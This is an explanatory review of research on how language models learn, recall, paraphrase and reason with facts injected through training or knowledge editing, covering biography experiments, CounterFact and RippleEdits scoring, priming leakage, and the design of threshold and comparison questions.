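Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments suggest why a model can recite a fact but fail to answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For each person, they wrote a six-sentence biography that gave these facts in a fixed order. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. Fine-tuning had already taught the models the question format, so an unfamiliar format could not explain a failure.

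| Biographies of each person in the training data | Accuracy on the other half |
| --- | --- |
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and shuffled orders | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% came mostly from questions about birth dates, which always appeared straight after the name. The model answered 33% of those correctly and did poorly on the other attributes.

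Allen-Zhu and Li looked for where the model kept each attribute using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. They fed the model a biography, stopped it just before each attribute, and had the probe predict all six attributes from the model's state there. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time at earlier stops, but nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict almost every attribute at the first stop, before the text had mentioned any of them.

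The first model had therefore tied the employer to all the text before it. It had learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta", and a question that gives only a name supplies none of those cues. The second model had tied the employer to the name, probably because the name was the only reliable cue when the surrounding sentences kept changing. In a second kind of probe, the model was given only the name, and this probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

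The model could answer questions about people who had only one biography, as long as other people had several. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about that group only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead did not have this effect. A commercial model has been trained on many differently worded descriptions of real people, which may help it answer some paraphrased questions about an invented person after training on a single wording.

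Heinzerling and Inui's experiment seems to show the opposite. Their model also learned each fact in one wording, but after further training on at most 500 examples of a new form, it could answer at least 90% of all the birthplace questions in most of the forms they tried. Allen-Zhu and Li's model was trained on questions and answers about 50,000 people and still failed on questions about the others. The training texts differed in a way that fits the probing result. "S was born in O" puts the place almost directly after the name, so the model has little else to tie it to, whereas the employer in a biography comes after four other attributes. Pretraining also matters, since accuracy on the least similar forms stayed between 1% and 4% even after 500 examples when Heinzerling and Inui started from a version of RoBERTa with no pretraining.

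Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how the gap between recitation and paraphrase formed. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added short passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. At every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the final words of three kinds of test sentence. The first repeated a sentence from the passage. The second paraphrased it, changing "historically known for its centralized sub-planet distribution" to "previously recognized for its focused distribution of sub-planets", for example. The third required combining several sentences from the passage.

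Each time the model saw a passage, the probabilities of the exact sentence, the paraphrase and the combination rose, then began to fall. The rise was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for the paraphrase, and smallest for the combination. When the model saw the passage ten times, reworded each time instead of identical, the difference between the exact sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Identical repetition gave larger gains at first, but the model also forgot faster, and both methods ended at similar levels.

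### Near copies that need another answer

Heinzerling and Inui distinguish three ways a model might learn a statement such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". With rote memorisation, it can complete only that sentence or something very close to it. With generic association, it links Obama with Hawaii but ignores the relation in the question, so it would also answer "Hawaii" if asked where he studied law. With fact memorisation, it has learned how Obama and Hawaii are related. Paraphrases can expose rote memorisation, but a model with only a generic association will pass them.

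Their training data included statements about places of death to discourage the model from giving a person's birthplace in answer to every question about them. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so a model that always answers "Ulm" gets half of the statements about him wrong. Training on both facts therefore encouraged the model to distinguish birth from death. In *FineTuneBench*, each news question had one answer, and nothing in the training data discouraged the model from answering "103 degrees" whenever a question mentioned Dodger Stadium.

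A contrast question can change a detail such as the date, ask about another attribute of the same subject, or ask about the same attribute of a neighbouring subject. Evaluators also use unrelated questions to check for wider damage.

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) showed that a method can do well on paraphrases but badly on other questions. They started with a model that labels claims as true or false and reversed its label for one claim at a time. Fine-tuning only the first layer always changed the label for the exact wording, but changed it for only 42% of paraphrases. It preserved 99% of the model's other answers. Fine-tuning every layer changed the label for 96% of paraphrases but preserved only 87% of the other answers.

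The conflict can be avoided. De Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to choose the weight changes, with a constraint that kept the model's other predictions close to what they had been. When that network's training included paraphrases, the model gave the new label for 95% of test paraphrases, and nearly 99% of its other answers stayed the same. In their question-answering experiment, every method scored higher on paraphrases written by people than on machine-made ones. They suspect that some of the machine-made paraphrases had changed the meaning or read badly, which would make them faulty test items.

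### Neighbouring subjects

De Cao and colleagues worked on knowledge editing, which aims to change single facts in a model and leave everything else alone. Researchers in this field made contrast questions a standard test, usually called "specificity" or "locality". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the most widely used set, CounterFact, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It has 21,919 false statements to teach a model, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the scoring with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The direct and paraphrased prompts count as correct if the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", and a prompt about the Louvre counts as correct if "Paris" still has the higher probability.

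Meng and colleagues combine the three percentages (E for the direct prompt, P for paraphrases and N for neighbours) in a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N)

The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Neighbours | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
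| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning scores very high on the first two columns, but the edited model also preferred the new answer for nine out of ten neighbours. An ordinary average would give it 69, while the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score, gives it 25.5. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the model then failed half of the paraphrases. ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, did well on all three. It edits one layer so that the model retrieves the new answer when it processes the subject's name. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that facts are usable when they are tied to the name.

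These scores come from single edits. Fine-tuning here meant adjusting one layer to fit one false statement, so the 10.3% can't be used to predict what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on hundreds of facts. The scoring also compares only two answers, so an edited model that placed the Louvre in London would still pass if it ranked Paris above Rome.

The choice of neighbours greatly affects how much damage a test detects. An older question set, zsRE, checks each edit with a randomly chosen unrelated fact. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, its accuracy on those facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbours, the same method lowered the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which still uses both sets, describes CounterFact as harder for this reason.

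However, as *SAKE* (2025) points out, CounterFact's neighbours always have a different subject but the same relation and the same old answer. In one record, reprinted in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), the edit changes the soprano Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. One neighbour is the philosopher Leibniz, who also worked in Vienna but otherwise has little in common with her. CounterFact has no questions about Kurz's other attributes, which are the ones that would reveal a generic association. RippleEdits, another set of editing questions, includes these, as well as prompts that use an alias for the subject and so work as paraphrases.

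When a contrast question is about the same subject as the edited fact, the evaluator must be sure that the edit should not change the answer. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of changing the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. A model that then places his birth in Canada might be drawing a sensible inference, so his birthplace makes a poor contrast question. A question about his gender works well because it doesn't depend on his citizenship.

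Evaluators also need the model's answers from before the edit, because the original model may already have been wrong. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two editing methods left GPT-2 XL describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist too. The unedited model had wrongly called Millikan an astronomer, so the evidence of a side effect is that his field changed.

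Some side effects appear only when the prompt mentions the new fact. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) therefore puts the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". This is closer to a real conversation, where consecutive questions are often related. However, the false sentence could also distract an unedited model. Giving the same prompts to the original model would show how much of the error comes from this distraction.

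An invented person such as Zihipel has no old answer to preserve. The nearest equivalent test is to ask for the weight of someone whose weight was not in the training data and count how often the model outputs 189.

### Leaks into unrelated answers

A new fact can also affect answers on logically unrelated topics. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, while the models were also learning an ordinary task. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. One text, about hurricanes, presented vermilion as the colour of joy. A model trained on it wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

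Sun and colleagues measured this with a priming score:

priming = average over test prompts of [p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt)]

The score is a ratio, so it can be high even if the model's answers stay the same. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a score of 100 but will still almost never appear. However, Sun and colleagues confirmed that higher probabilities led models to produce the keywords more often.

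The amount of leakage could be predicted from the probability the model gave the keyword in its training text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to leak, and those above that level leaked very little. The pattern held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. By this rule, a weight of 189 pounds, to which a model might assign a probability of 0.01, should rarely turn up in unrelated answers. Rome, as the site of the Eiffel Tower, is more likely to. Evaluators could use this probability to decide which facts most need contrast questions.

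A colour leaked mainly into answers to other questions about colour, and much less into answers about countries or jobs. Leakage was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to reduce priming. Rewriting a text so that its earlier words made the keyword less surprising reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced it by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. In both cases, the model could still complete the training text, but this tests only recitation, and they did not report whether the model could still answer paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues' first-layer results show that a change can leave other answers unchanged because it works for only one wording.

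### Reading the two scores together

Suppose evaluators train three models on the first-pitch temperatures at 50 baseball games. Each game has one direct question, one paraphrased question and one contrast question, which moves the date to 2030 so that the correct answer is "I don't know". All three models answer all 50 direct questions correctly.

| Model | Paraphrased, out of 50 | Date changed, out of 50 | Games with both right |
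| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied to the wording | 10 | 46 | 6 to 10 |
| Over-applies the answer | 48 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Has the fact | 46 | 45 | 41 to 45 |

On the paraphrases alone, the second model would rank first, and on the changed dates alone, the first model would. The two scores average 56%, 51% and 91% for the three models, which puts the third model first but makes the other two look alike, although they fail in opposite ways. The last column counts the games for which a model gets both questions right. The lower limit is the sum of the two scores minus 50 (or zero, if that is negative), and the upper limit is the smaller of the two scores. An evaluator who has the individual answers can count the exact number.

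In *FineTuneBench*, GPT-4o mini resembled the second model. It answered nearly all the paraphrased news questions correctly, but it got both the paraphrase and the changed-date question right for at most 4% of the facts. GPT-4o failed nearly half of the paraphrases and almost all of the changed-date questions, a combination that is not in the table. It seems to have responded to how closely a question resembled a trained one, since changing the year alters one word and a paraphrase alters many.

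Models may also score low on changed dates because they have learned never to decline, since every training example had a short, definite answer. The wrong answers help to separate the two explanations. "103 degrees" for a game in 2030 is an over-applied answer, while "88 degrees" is a guess. Contrast questions with a known answer avoid this ambiguity. They also don't go out of date. Wu and colleagues' printed example moves the game to September 2025, which was in the future when they wrote it but has now passed.

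When the right response to the contrast questions is "I don't know", a model that has learned nothing and declines every question gets a perfect contrast score but a paraphrase score of zero.

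## Secondary questions: drawing a conclusion from one learned fact

Unlike a paraphrased question, a secondary question has a different answer from the trained question, and the model must work out that answer from the injected fact. Evaluators use the label for several kinds of task, each of which requires different knowledge besides the fact.

| What the model must do | Injected fact | Secondary question | What else it must know |
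| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return part of the fact | Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | In which year was she born? | Which part of a date is the year |
| Check it against a threshold | Zihipel weighs 189 pounds. | Is Zihipel over 150 pounds? | That 189 is more than 150 |
| Put it in a category | Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Was she born in an even month? | That October is month ten, and ten is even |
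| Apply it to a case | Zorvathine, an invented metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. | How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid? | That turning a solid into a liquid means melting it |
| State a consequence | The same fact about Zorvathine | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | That liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C |

The Zorvathine questions come from O'Neill and colleagues, and Anya Forger is one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

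If a model can give Anya's full birth date but not the year, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the cause of the error. But if it gets the vessel question wrong, it may not know how cold liquid nitrogen is. Questions about a case are harder in another way, because they often leave out the attribute that matters. The vignette about a seven-year-old with narcolepsy doesn't mention a minimum age, so the model has to recognise that the age rule applies. When a question asks about a consequence of a fact, the evaluator must also be sure that the consequence follows, since someone who lives in Paris, for example, probably speaks French but might not.

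Evaluators can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by testing each piece of required knowledge separately. Allen-Zhu and Li use the example "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" A model may get this wrong because it hasn't learned that he was born in 1942, because it hasn't learned what "odd" means, or because it has learned both but fails to combine them. If it correctly answers "When was Joe Biden born?" and "Is 1942 odd?", evaluators can rule out the first two explanations. A model may also get the original question right because its training data contained the same question in other words.

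Evaluators should ask these separate questions after fine-tuning as well as before, because training on new facts can damage old knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93% early in fine-tuning, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. It stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts. A fine-tuned model could therefore fail the vessel question because it has lost what it knew about nitrogen.

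### Derived questions about people the model knows

In *Knowledge Manipulation*, first released in 2023 as a companion to their biography study, Allen-Zhu and Li ran a test that excludes most of these explanations. They reused the small models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each of the 100,000 people. These models could learn to give almost every birth date and 98% of university majors when asked directly. They then fine-tuned the models on derived questions about 2,500 to 50,000 of the people and tested them on the same kinds of question about 50,000 others. The models had trained on the biographies of these 50,000 people, but not on any derived questions about them.

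The thousands of worked examples gave the models ample opportunity to learn what a question such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" means. The models in *FineTuneBench* were not trained on examples of this kind.

A model that could give a full birth date might still do poorly when asked only for the year. The biographies wrote dates in the American order, so the model had learned to produce the year after the month and day and could not reliably produce it without them.

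A similar problem arose when a question asked for both a person's employer and the city where they worked. If the biographies always named the employer first, the models answered almost perfectly when the question also asked for the employer first, but much less accurately when it asked for the city first. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies removed the problem.

For the category questions, Allen-Zhu and Li used birth months and majors. They gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99, with computer science at 0 and music at 99. They trained some models to answer directly. For the others, half the training answers began with the attribute, as in "October. Yes." The table compares the first group with the second group when the second group's test answers began with the attribute. All figures are percentages except the number of people.

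| Question | Guess rate | People in training | Direct answer | Attribute written first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the birth month even? | 50 | 2,500 | 60.4 | 77.8 |
| Was the birth month even? | 50 | 10,000 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Was the birth month even? | 50 | 50,000 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| What is the birth month as a number? | 8.3 | 10,000 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| What is the major's luckiness number? | 1 | 50,000 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
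| What is the remainder when that number is divided by 5? | 20 | 50,000 | 31.6 | 99.3 |

Deciding whether a month is even involves only 12 cases, and 10,000 people include more than 800 examples of each. Yet a model that answered directly was wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

The last two rows of the table show that the difficult step is working out which group a major belongs to. Each luckiness number belongs to one major, so it acts as another name for that major, and the models learned to give it directly. Each remainder covers 20 unrelated majors, so a model has to identify the major and then work out its group. The models did only a little better than guessing on this task when they didn't write the major down.

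Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently learn even a single step of this kind without written reasoning. Their results for months were better, since direct answers reached 95.3% with enough training. The gap at 10,000 people was also smaller when they repeated the experiment with a Llama model of the same size, which scored 86.3% when it answered directly and 93.8% when it wrote the month first.

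### Why writing the attribute helps

Once a model had written the correct month, it rarely made a mistake about whether the month was even. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the others, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%,

which is close to the 94.2% it actually scored.

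A likely explanation is that a model computes each token through a fixed series of layers, and a fact retrieved from the weights may only become available in the later ones. That would leave few layers for turning "October" into "even". Once the model has written "October", the word enters at the first layer like any other word in the prompt, so all the layers can work on it.

Two observations fit this explanation, though the experiments don't prove it. Adding filler words before the answer made no noticeable difference, so the model needed the attribute itself, not just more tokens. GPT-4 could also tell, without writing out the sum, whether two numbers in its prompt added up to an even number, so recognizing even numbers was not the obstacle.

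Better recall didn't help either. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the tests with a model that they had first fine-tuned on direct questions, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" With 10,000 people, its accuracy on even months was 76.4%, compared with 75.9% without this extra step. With 50,000 people, its accuracy on luckiness remainders was 30.0%, compared with 31.6%. The extra training had taught the model to answer with an attribute, but had given it no practice in using the attribute to work out another answer.

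Training on examples with the attribute written out helped only a little when the model had to answer without writing it out. Accuracy on whether a month was even was 80.3% with 10,000 people. A perfect score on direct questions therefore does not reliably predict how a model will do on secondary ones.

Written reasoning can also help a model recall a fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) collected the facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while reasoning and put them in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model recalled more answers with these facts than without them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* contrasts this with deriving an answer from other facts. A model that can't recall where the band Oasis played its first show might work out an answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that a certain Manchester club hosted new bands. A model can't derive a random weight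 this way, so if written reasoning turns a wrong answer about Zihipel into a reliably right one, it has helped the model recall or use the number 189.

### What newer models can do

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their controlled experiments on small models built in 2023 and 2024. They also tested GPT-4 on 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. It gave the right birth date for 99% of them, but was right only 50.7% of the time when it had to answer just yes or no to whether each person was born in an even month. In a 2025 version of the paper, they report that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed on the same kinds of example, but give no accuracy figures for these models.

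More recent models do much better on facts from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, uses questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall the age and identify the matching element without writing anything before its answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%.

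*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a further advance later in the year. For one question, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30%. The test is informal, with 24 prompts, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

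The post suggests that Astra may benefit from a looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. A retrieved fact could then return to the early layers without first being written out as text, which would remove the obstacle described above. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

Neither test shows what these models can do with facts they learn in fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) comes closer, because it fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, which is all that most secondary questions require.

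In some 2026 results, models still state injected facts much more often than they use them. O'Neill and colleagues tested fine-tuned Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, again without written reasoning. An answer to the vessel question met their lenient standard even if it only stated the fact about Zorvathine, but it met their strict standard only if it concluded that the vessel would melt. When the training text only repeated the fact, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. With varied training examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. A small model can therefore learn to draw conclusions from a new fact, but this depends heavily on the training text.

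### Guessing the answer to a threshold question

A model can answer many yes-or-no questions correctly without knowing the facts behind them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models scored 38% to 63% on secondary questions before any fine-tuning. How often a guess is correct depends on the thresholds the evaluator chooses.

Suppose people's weights are spread evenly from 100 to 250 pounds, and every question asks whether someone weighs over 150. The share of people above the threshold is

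(250 − 150) / (250 − 100) = 2/3,

so a model that always answers "yes" is right two times in three.

Choosing a random threshold for each person defeats this strategy but allows another. A model that has learned the usual range of weights can answer "yes" whenever the threshold is below 175, the middle of the range, and "no" whenever it is above. If the thresholds are also spread evenly from 100 to 250, the model will be right 75% of the time.

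A better method is to ask about thresholds on both sides of the true value. For Zihipel, who weighs 189 pounds, the evaluator could ask "Is Zihipel over 179 pounds?" and "Is Zihipel over 199 pounds?" in separate conversations. The model gets credit only if it says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The table shows how often three strategies would get credit without knowledge of the weight.

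| Strategy | Threshold always 150 | Random threshold | Both right, thresholds 10 pounds either side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always say "yes" | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Say "yes" if the threshold is below 175 | 67% | 75% | 13% |

The last strategy gets both questions right only for people who weigh between 165 and 185 pounds, a 20-pound span in a 150-pound range.

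Both questions in a pair should use the same wording, with only the threshold changed. If the questions are instead "Is Zihipel over 179 pounds?" and "Is Zihipel under 199 pounds?", the correct answer to both is "yes", so a model biased towards "yes" would pass. Evaluators can also vary the distance between the thresholds. A model that succeeds when the thresholds are 50 pounds either side of the true weight but fails when they are 10 pounds either side may have learned only roughly how heavy the person is.

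When the fact is a change to an existing rule, the case must fall between the old and new thresholds. The minimum age for pitolisant fell from 18 to 6, so only questions about patients aged 6 to 17 test whether the model learned the change. A 20-year-old qualifies under both rules. Because the right answer for every patient aged 6 to 17 is "yes", the evaluator should also ask about a five-year-old, who doesn't qualify under either rule, to catch a model that always answers "yes".

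Categories of unequal size cause a similar problem. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answers New York when asked where someone works will be right that often.

### Logical consequences of an edit

Changing a fact a model already holds can require changes to other facts, which editing researchers call ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits question set to test them. One of its six categories, logical generalisation, covers conclusions that follow from the edit by a rule. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, her other children become that person's siblings, and if an edit moves Rome to France, the Colosseum moves there too.

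Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. A script applied these rules to 4,000 edits and used templates to word the resulting questions. Half the edits add real, recent facts, and the other half replace true facts with false ones.

They scored a question only if the edit had worked and the model had shown that it knew the other facts the question required. For example, before asking about a person's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it discards many questions. For GPT-2 XL, an average of only 29% of the questions on the recent facts remained.

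The models often failed to draw the conclusions. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly when the false facts were about randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% when they were about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the model's stored information about them has to change.

They also tried putting the edit in the prompt, introduced by the words "Imagine that". For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on popular subjects was 57.2% with the edit in the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. A model can therefore miss many of these conclusions even when the prompt states the edited fact, so changing the weights isn't the only cause of failure. The much larger GPT-3 scored only 31.0% with the fact in the prompt, partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 logical questions, it declined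 49, compared with 28 for LLaMA.

Whether logical generalisation is the hardest category in RippleEdits, as *ChainEdit* (2025) says, depends on the editing method. Cohen and colleagues give GPT-2's average scores in four of the categories. Of these, logical generalisation had the lowest score with ROME, at 26.5%, but the highest with MEND, at 39.1%. (MEND uses a separately trained network to adjust the weight changes.) Some of the logical questions also ask for a fact in reverse, which is a separate difficulty. For example, after an edit that names Nicholas Carminowe as the musician Prince's sibling, one question asks who Carminowe's sibling is.

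*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses RippleEdits but warns against comparing methods by these scores. Its scores covered only the edits that had worked, which ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. Suppose one method succeeds on 18 of 100 edits and the model draws the right conclusion from 60% of those, while another succeeds on 99 and the model draws the right conclusion from 40%. The first method has the higher score, but it produces about 11 usable edits and the second about 40. Reporting the share of all attempted edits that both succeed and lead to the right conclusion avoids this problem.

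### Valid and false inferences

A model can also draw conclusions that don't follow from a new fact. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that valid and false inferences can come from the same process, which they call out-of-context reasoning. In this process, a model draws conclusions from facts that were in its training data but are not in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues divided invented people into five groups and gave each group a fact and a second statement. For one group, the fact might be "lives in Paris" and the second statement "speaks French". The training data included the fact for everyone, but the second statement for only 20% of the people. They then tested whether the model would apply the second statement to the other 80%. In four other versions of the experiment, the pairings were arbitrary. For example, people who lived in a certain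 country might all code in Java.

Each score is the average rank of the expected answer among the ten possible answers, with 0 as the top position. Random guessing among all ten would average 4.5, and random guessing among only the answers of the right type, such as languages, would average 2. With the real link between cities and languages, the five models averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairings, the results ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, and 17 of the 20 were below 2. The models therefore usually learned the arbitrary link too, although less reliably than the real one. As few as four examples per group could be enough.

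Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a very small model, a transformer with a single layer. If it stores two of its weight matrices separately, training favours solutions in which their product has a small nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows follow a shared pattern. A simplified example has one row for each person and one column for each statement:

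| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with both statements in training | 1 | 1 |
| Person with only the city in training | 1 | x |

If x = 0, the singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62, which sum to 2.24. If x = 1, they are 2 and 0, which sum to 2, the lowest possible total. Training therefore favours the solution in which the second person also speaks French. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "Codes in Java", because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. When Huang and colleagues merged the two weight matrices into one, the small model no longer made these inferences.

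The mathematics covers only this one-layer model. The experiments show that larger models behave similarly, but not that they do so for the same reason. The arbitrary inferences are also not clearly errors. If everyone in the training data who lives in a certain country codes in Java, a person might reasonably guess that the next resident does too.

Accidental patterns in the training data can mislead evaluators by producing right or wrong answers to secondary questions. If every invented farmer weighs over 150 pounds, a model can answer the threshold question from the person's job. Wu and colleagues made such patterns less likely by drawing each attribute at random, though with only 25 people some may still appear by chance. Evaluators can also ask about conclusions that the facts don't support, such as whether Raul, who lives in Paris, codes in Java. If a model answers "yes" to this as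 readily as to whether he speaks French, it may be relying on association in both cases.

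## Comparison questions: using two learned facts at once

To answer "Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem?" without help from the prompt, a model has to recall both weights, keep them available, and check whether Zihipel's is greater. The question contains neither weight, whereas a secondary question such as "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" includes one of the two numbers to be compared.

A chained question also needs two facts, but the second lookup depends on the first. For example, a model must identify Tobameqem's doctor before it can retrieve the doctor's weight. In a comparison, the two lookups are independent, so a model can do both at the same time. This difference largely determines which of the two skills carries over to new facts.

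### How far one fact goes

Guessing "yes" or "no" at random scores about 50%, but a model that has learned only one of the two facts can do much better. Suppose people's weights are spread evenly from 100 to 250 pounds, and the model has learned that Labigih weighs 129 pounds but nothing about the other person. Only 19% of people weigh less than 129 pounds, so "Labigih is lighter" will be right 81% of the time. If the model has instead learned only that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, "Zihipel is heavier" will be right 59% of the time.

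If p is the share of people who weigh less than the person the model knows about, its best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average over all possible people is

∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/4.

A score of 75% therefore doesn't show that a model combined two facts. A model can reach this score with any distribution of weights if the evaluator pairs people at random and ties are rare, because it only needs to know whether one person's weight is above or below the median.

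Asking for the difference between the two values makes this shortcut almost useless. A model that knows only Zihipel's weight is unlikely to guess the exact difference in pounds between Zihipel's weight and Tobameqem's.

### Ranking and subtraction

Allen-Zhu and Li tested both kinds of question on their biography models. The ranking questions asked whether one person's university major was luckier than another's, using the same arbitrary luckiness numbers as their secondary questions. The subtraction questions asked how much luckier it was. For example, Anya Forger studied communications (luckiness 28) and Sabrina Zuberg studied music (luckiness 99), so the correct answers when comparing Anya with Sabrina are "No" and −71. Allen-Zhu and Li also asked both kinds of question about birth months.

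As with the secondary questions, the test covered people who appeared in the models' training data only in biographies. The table gives the results, in percent, for a training group of 50,000 people.

| Question | Guess rate | Direct answer | Both attributes written first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the first person's birth month later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the difference between the months? | 8.3 | 67.2 | 95.4 |
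| Is the first person's major luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

With the majors written out, the models compared them almost perfectly. Without them, they did little better than guessing.

The results for months are more encouraging. A model that knew only one of the two months could score at most 75% on the ranking question and 8.3% on the subtraction question, so the models must often have combined two months without writing either down. The ranking score alone is not always enough to establish this. With 25,000 people in training, the models scored 75.6% on ranking, which knowing one month could almost explain, but their 46.7% on subtraction was far above the 8.3% limit.

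In a larger experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li used five million biographies, a bigger model and 2.5 million people in the training group. Direct answers to the question about luckier majors then reached 69.7%, or 73.0% if the model had first practised stating people's attributes. The paper's text describes this as barely better than random, which is true of the smaller experiments but not of these scores. Both scores are below 75%, though, and the matching subtraction scores were only 1.2% and 3.8%, so the model may have learned only to judge whether one of the majors was generally lucky. The low subtraction scores don't prove this, because subtraction is harder than ranking.

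Practice stating attributes made little difference to secondary questions, but it sometimes helped with comparisons. In a small Llama model, it raised direct accuracy on ranking months from 64.3% to 82.9%.

### Training long after the model fits the data

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) got better results by training for much longer. They invented 1,000 entities and gave each one a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age. Each attribute had 20 possible values in a fixed order. The model had to compare two entities on an attribute, for example by saying whether the first was younger than the second, older, or the same age.

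The training data contained all 20,000 individual facts, along with many comparisons that used only 90% of them. The other 10% appeared only as individual statements, and in the hardest test the model had to compare two of these. An injected fact is usually like those 10%, because it appears in the training data as a statement but not in any comparison.

A small eight-layer transformer soon fitted the training data but could not yet answer new comparison questions reliably. It learned to do so only after much more training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It could then also compare facts it had seen only on their own, not in comparisons.

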